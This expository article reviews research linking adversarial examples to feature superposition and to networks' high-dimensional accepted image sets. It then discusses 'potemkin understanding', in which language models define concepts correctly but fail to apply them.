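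Slight overlaps add up when there are many features. If 1,000 other features each overlap with the target by 0.05, an attacker who changes each of them by 0.01 in the right direction moves the target's reading by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic in their linear explanation of adversarial examples, with pixels instead of stored features.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

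In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions. They also became more than three times as vulnerable to changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length, according to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

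Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment to 100 features and a layer of 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features were present in the data to control how much superposition developed. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, and features interfered with one another about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the adversarially trained ones.

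Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They also propose, but did not test, a new explanation for the experiment in which a network learned about real cats from pictures of birds altered towards "cat": the alteration activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, and a second network can learn those features from the altered pictures.

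Stevinson and colleagues worked out which attack superposition should produce. In their artificial task, an input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack instead of assuming that it had stayed the same. If E holds the weights that compress the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions of the correct class and a wrong one, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to

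Eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attack changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to that class's overlap with w_k − w_j. Attacks that followed the gradient pointed almost exactly along w_k − w_j, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), while random changes scored 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

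The same geometry affected how often attacks on one network transferred to another. When features occurred independently in the training data, networks arranged them differently from one training run to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data linked features in pairs, 33% transferred. When it linked them all in a fixed cycle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

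Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the final step. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Networks without a narrow layer showed the same pattern under stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

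These correlations show which classes an attack disturbs, but not that superposition made the attack possible. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that these image classifiers had low robustness, which was roughly the same at every width. Giving each class its own dimension in the last layer therefore did little to protect the classifiers, although features in earlier layers may still have overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

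### Robust networks that store more

If superposition were the general cause, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. To test this, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, needed to count features that nobody had labelled. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few items at a time out of a long list of candidate features. If p_i is the share of all activity that belongs to candidate i, the effective number of features is

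F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a layer of two neurons scores 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

Adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features in a network. Networks trained on two classes had up to twice as many features as without it, while networks trained on ten classes lost up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it must drop some.

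That contradicts the simple hypothesis that less superposition means more robustness. It also conflicts with evidence from Gorton and Lewis, who found that sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activity of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet more accurately when the networks were robust. They took this as a sign of less superposition. Neither study measured superposition directly. Something else about robust networks could make their activity easier to rebuild. The count used by Bereska and colleagues depends on the autoencoder's settings, so they recommend it only for comparisons.

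Perhaps the arrangement of the overlaps matters more than their number, which would reconcile the results. Gorton and Lewis found that their adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. So a network could store more features and still be more robust if their overlaps are harder to exploit. Nobody has yet shown how much of the vulnerability of large networks comes from superposition.

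### All the images a network would call a cat

Another approach ignores the inside of the network and examines the images it accepts. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

This is the set of all possible images for which the network gives class c a probability above 90%. D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If c is "cat", the set includes photographs of cats, but also the meaningless images that networks label with near certainty.

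No one can list such a set, so the researchers sampled it:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the probability of class c.
3. Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the probability passes 90%, and keep the image.

They collected a million such images and estimated in two ways how many dimensions these occupied. The first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the sample along its main directions:

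(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is along one line.

The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first. That factor is 2 along a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so this method gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

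| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, accepted images | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
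| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The researchers lowered the cut-off to 80% for ImageNet and used 0.6 for CLIP, which gives matching scores instead of probabilities. The set for a caption of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people do. They call this exponential misalignment and propose that it explains adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats fill nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

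### How far away the nearest "cat" is

To make the argument precise, the researchers modelled the accepted set as an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and has its centre at a random point. The average squared distance from a random image to its surface is then roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. A random value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between two such values averages 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that much to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts.

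With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. In simulations with ellipsoids about as large as an ordinary network's accepted set, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. But an attack that changes every value by 8 brightness levels has a squared length of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The model therefore explains why higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why attacks succeed with changes as small as the usual ones.

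The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have smaller accepted sets that lie farther from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the average dimension of the accepted sets fell, and their squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet showed similar trends.

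Samples from ordinary networks looked like noise, as did those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Some samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, even though the search started from noise and used only the network's own scores. These samples came from the network's classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

### What the dimensions measure

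The figure of 3,060 owes a lot to the noise from which the search starts. A fragile network needs only a slight change before it confidently calls noise a cat, and the search stops as soon as it does. By the participation-ratio formula, a million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would measure about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

dimensions. The same calculation for images of ImageNet size gives about 131,000, and the paper reports "over 130,000" for the ordinary ImageNet network. So for these networks the participation ratio mostly records how little the search had to change.

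That still differs from human vision, since a slight change to noise doesn't make people see a cat. But the two successful predictions are not independent. Images that barely move from their starting points keep the noise's high dimension, so a short distance almost automatically produces a high dimension. Adversarial training also makes a network's classifications harder to change from any starting point, which could by itself explain why both measures correlate with robust accuracy. A stronger test would reduce the dimension of a network's accepted sets by some other method and see whether attacks became harder.

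The comparison with people is weaker still, because it uses photographs to represent everything people would recognise. People also recognise cats in cartoons, blurred pictures and moderately noisy ones. Strictly, the human set also has all 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat when a photograph of one changes very slightly in any direction. The same holds for the set of images that a network classifies as cats if its scores change continuously, however robust the network is. The estimates of 10 to 20 therefore describe how photographs vary rather than the size of the human concept.

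A set's dimension also doesn't determine its volume. If every sample moved halfway towards the average image, the participation ratio would stay the same, but the volume of the set would shrink by a factor of 2^3072. Ordinary networks probably do accept vastly more images than people do, but the search's success from almost any noise is better evidence for this than the figure of 3,060.

For CLIP, the two sets hardly overlap. Ordinary photographs score only slightly higher than noise, which scores about 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.6 excludes nearly all real photographs of cats. The result for random letters suggests that the measured size has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. A more direct comparison would be to show people the sampled images and record how often they agree with the network's label. The recognisable deer suggests that people would agree more often with more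 robust networks.

### When a test made for people works for a machine

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when a test designed for people can show that a machine understands a concept. In one example, the language model GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that its words did not rhyme.

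They treat an understanding of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. The correct function is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and F_h is the set of functions that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody can answer it correctly and still misunderstand the concept:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

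The set of questions must also contain none that are unnecessary. As a simplified example, suppose people believe that the lines of a haiku have either 5, 7 and 5 syllables or 5, 8 and 5. One question about the second line is then enough to identify everyone who understands. A machine could answer that question correctly but still accept any short poem about nature as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

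A human test is valid for machines if F_l, the set of ways machines can interpret the concept, is the same as F_h, the set of ways people can. It is also valid if people share every misunderstanding that machines have. Without this weaker condition, a good score still predicts good scores on similar questions, just as test error predicts errors on similar photographs, but it doesn't show that the machine can use the concept elsewhere. KataGo's defeats are an example, since a person who could beat professionals at Go would not fall for a trap that novices can learn to avoid.

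Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also recognise examples, produce them under given constraints, and edit them to fit or not fit the concept. The average "potemkin rates" were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them.

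The first figure is double the models' error rate on the recognition questions, which was about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that random guessing, which would get half of these questions wrong, would score 100%. The paper describes this scaling only for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the figures for producing and editing examples appear to be ordinary error rates. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three figures.

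The post's more serious objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If they do, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The researchers also tried larger keystones, which required correct answers to some recognition questions as well as a correct definition. This only modestly improved the models' chances of answering ten further questions correctly. However, the researchers did not give the tasks to people, and relied on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The study therefore shows that these models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it, but without a human error rate it can't show how much more often this happens in models than in people.

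### Consistent models that still make mistakes

A second test checked whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. Another test started from exam questions that the model had answered correctly. The model wrote and answered related questions, then graded its answers, including some it had been told to make slightly wrong.

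One of Anthropic's Claude models once wrote a question about two people. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

The table gives error rates without the doubling, so guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Misjudged its own example | Misgraded its own answer |
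|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |

The models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their judgments about examples were almost always consistent, but they graded their own answers less accurately than the two models that answer directly. Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct understanding, because a model can apply the same wrong rule each time.

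Mancoridis and colleagues regard the grading errors as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any mistake that the model wrongly approves. The bound holds if every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, but the test also counts simple slips, such as losing track of a generation in a family tree, which people make even with concepts they understand.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Tests from 2026 suggest that related problems remain, though they don't repeat the study's comparison between defining a concept and using it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a prompt gave familiar terms new meanings, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of items. The errors are consistent with the model falling back on the usual meaning. People make this mistake too, for instance when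 they read a contract without checking how it defines an ordinary word.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice subtle errors in definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. One definition described backup parts that stay inactive "until a failure occurs", but omitted the original's requirement that the failure be in a primary part. The model supplied the missing condition itself instead of noticing the omission. A human expert might do the same, so this result needs a comparison with people, as the rhymes and haikus did.
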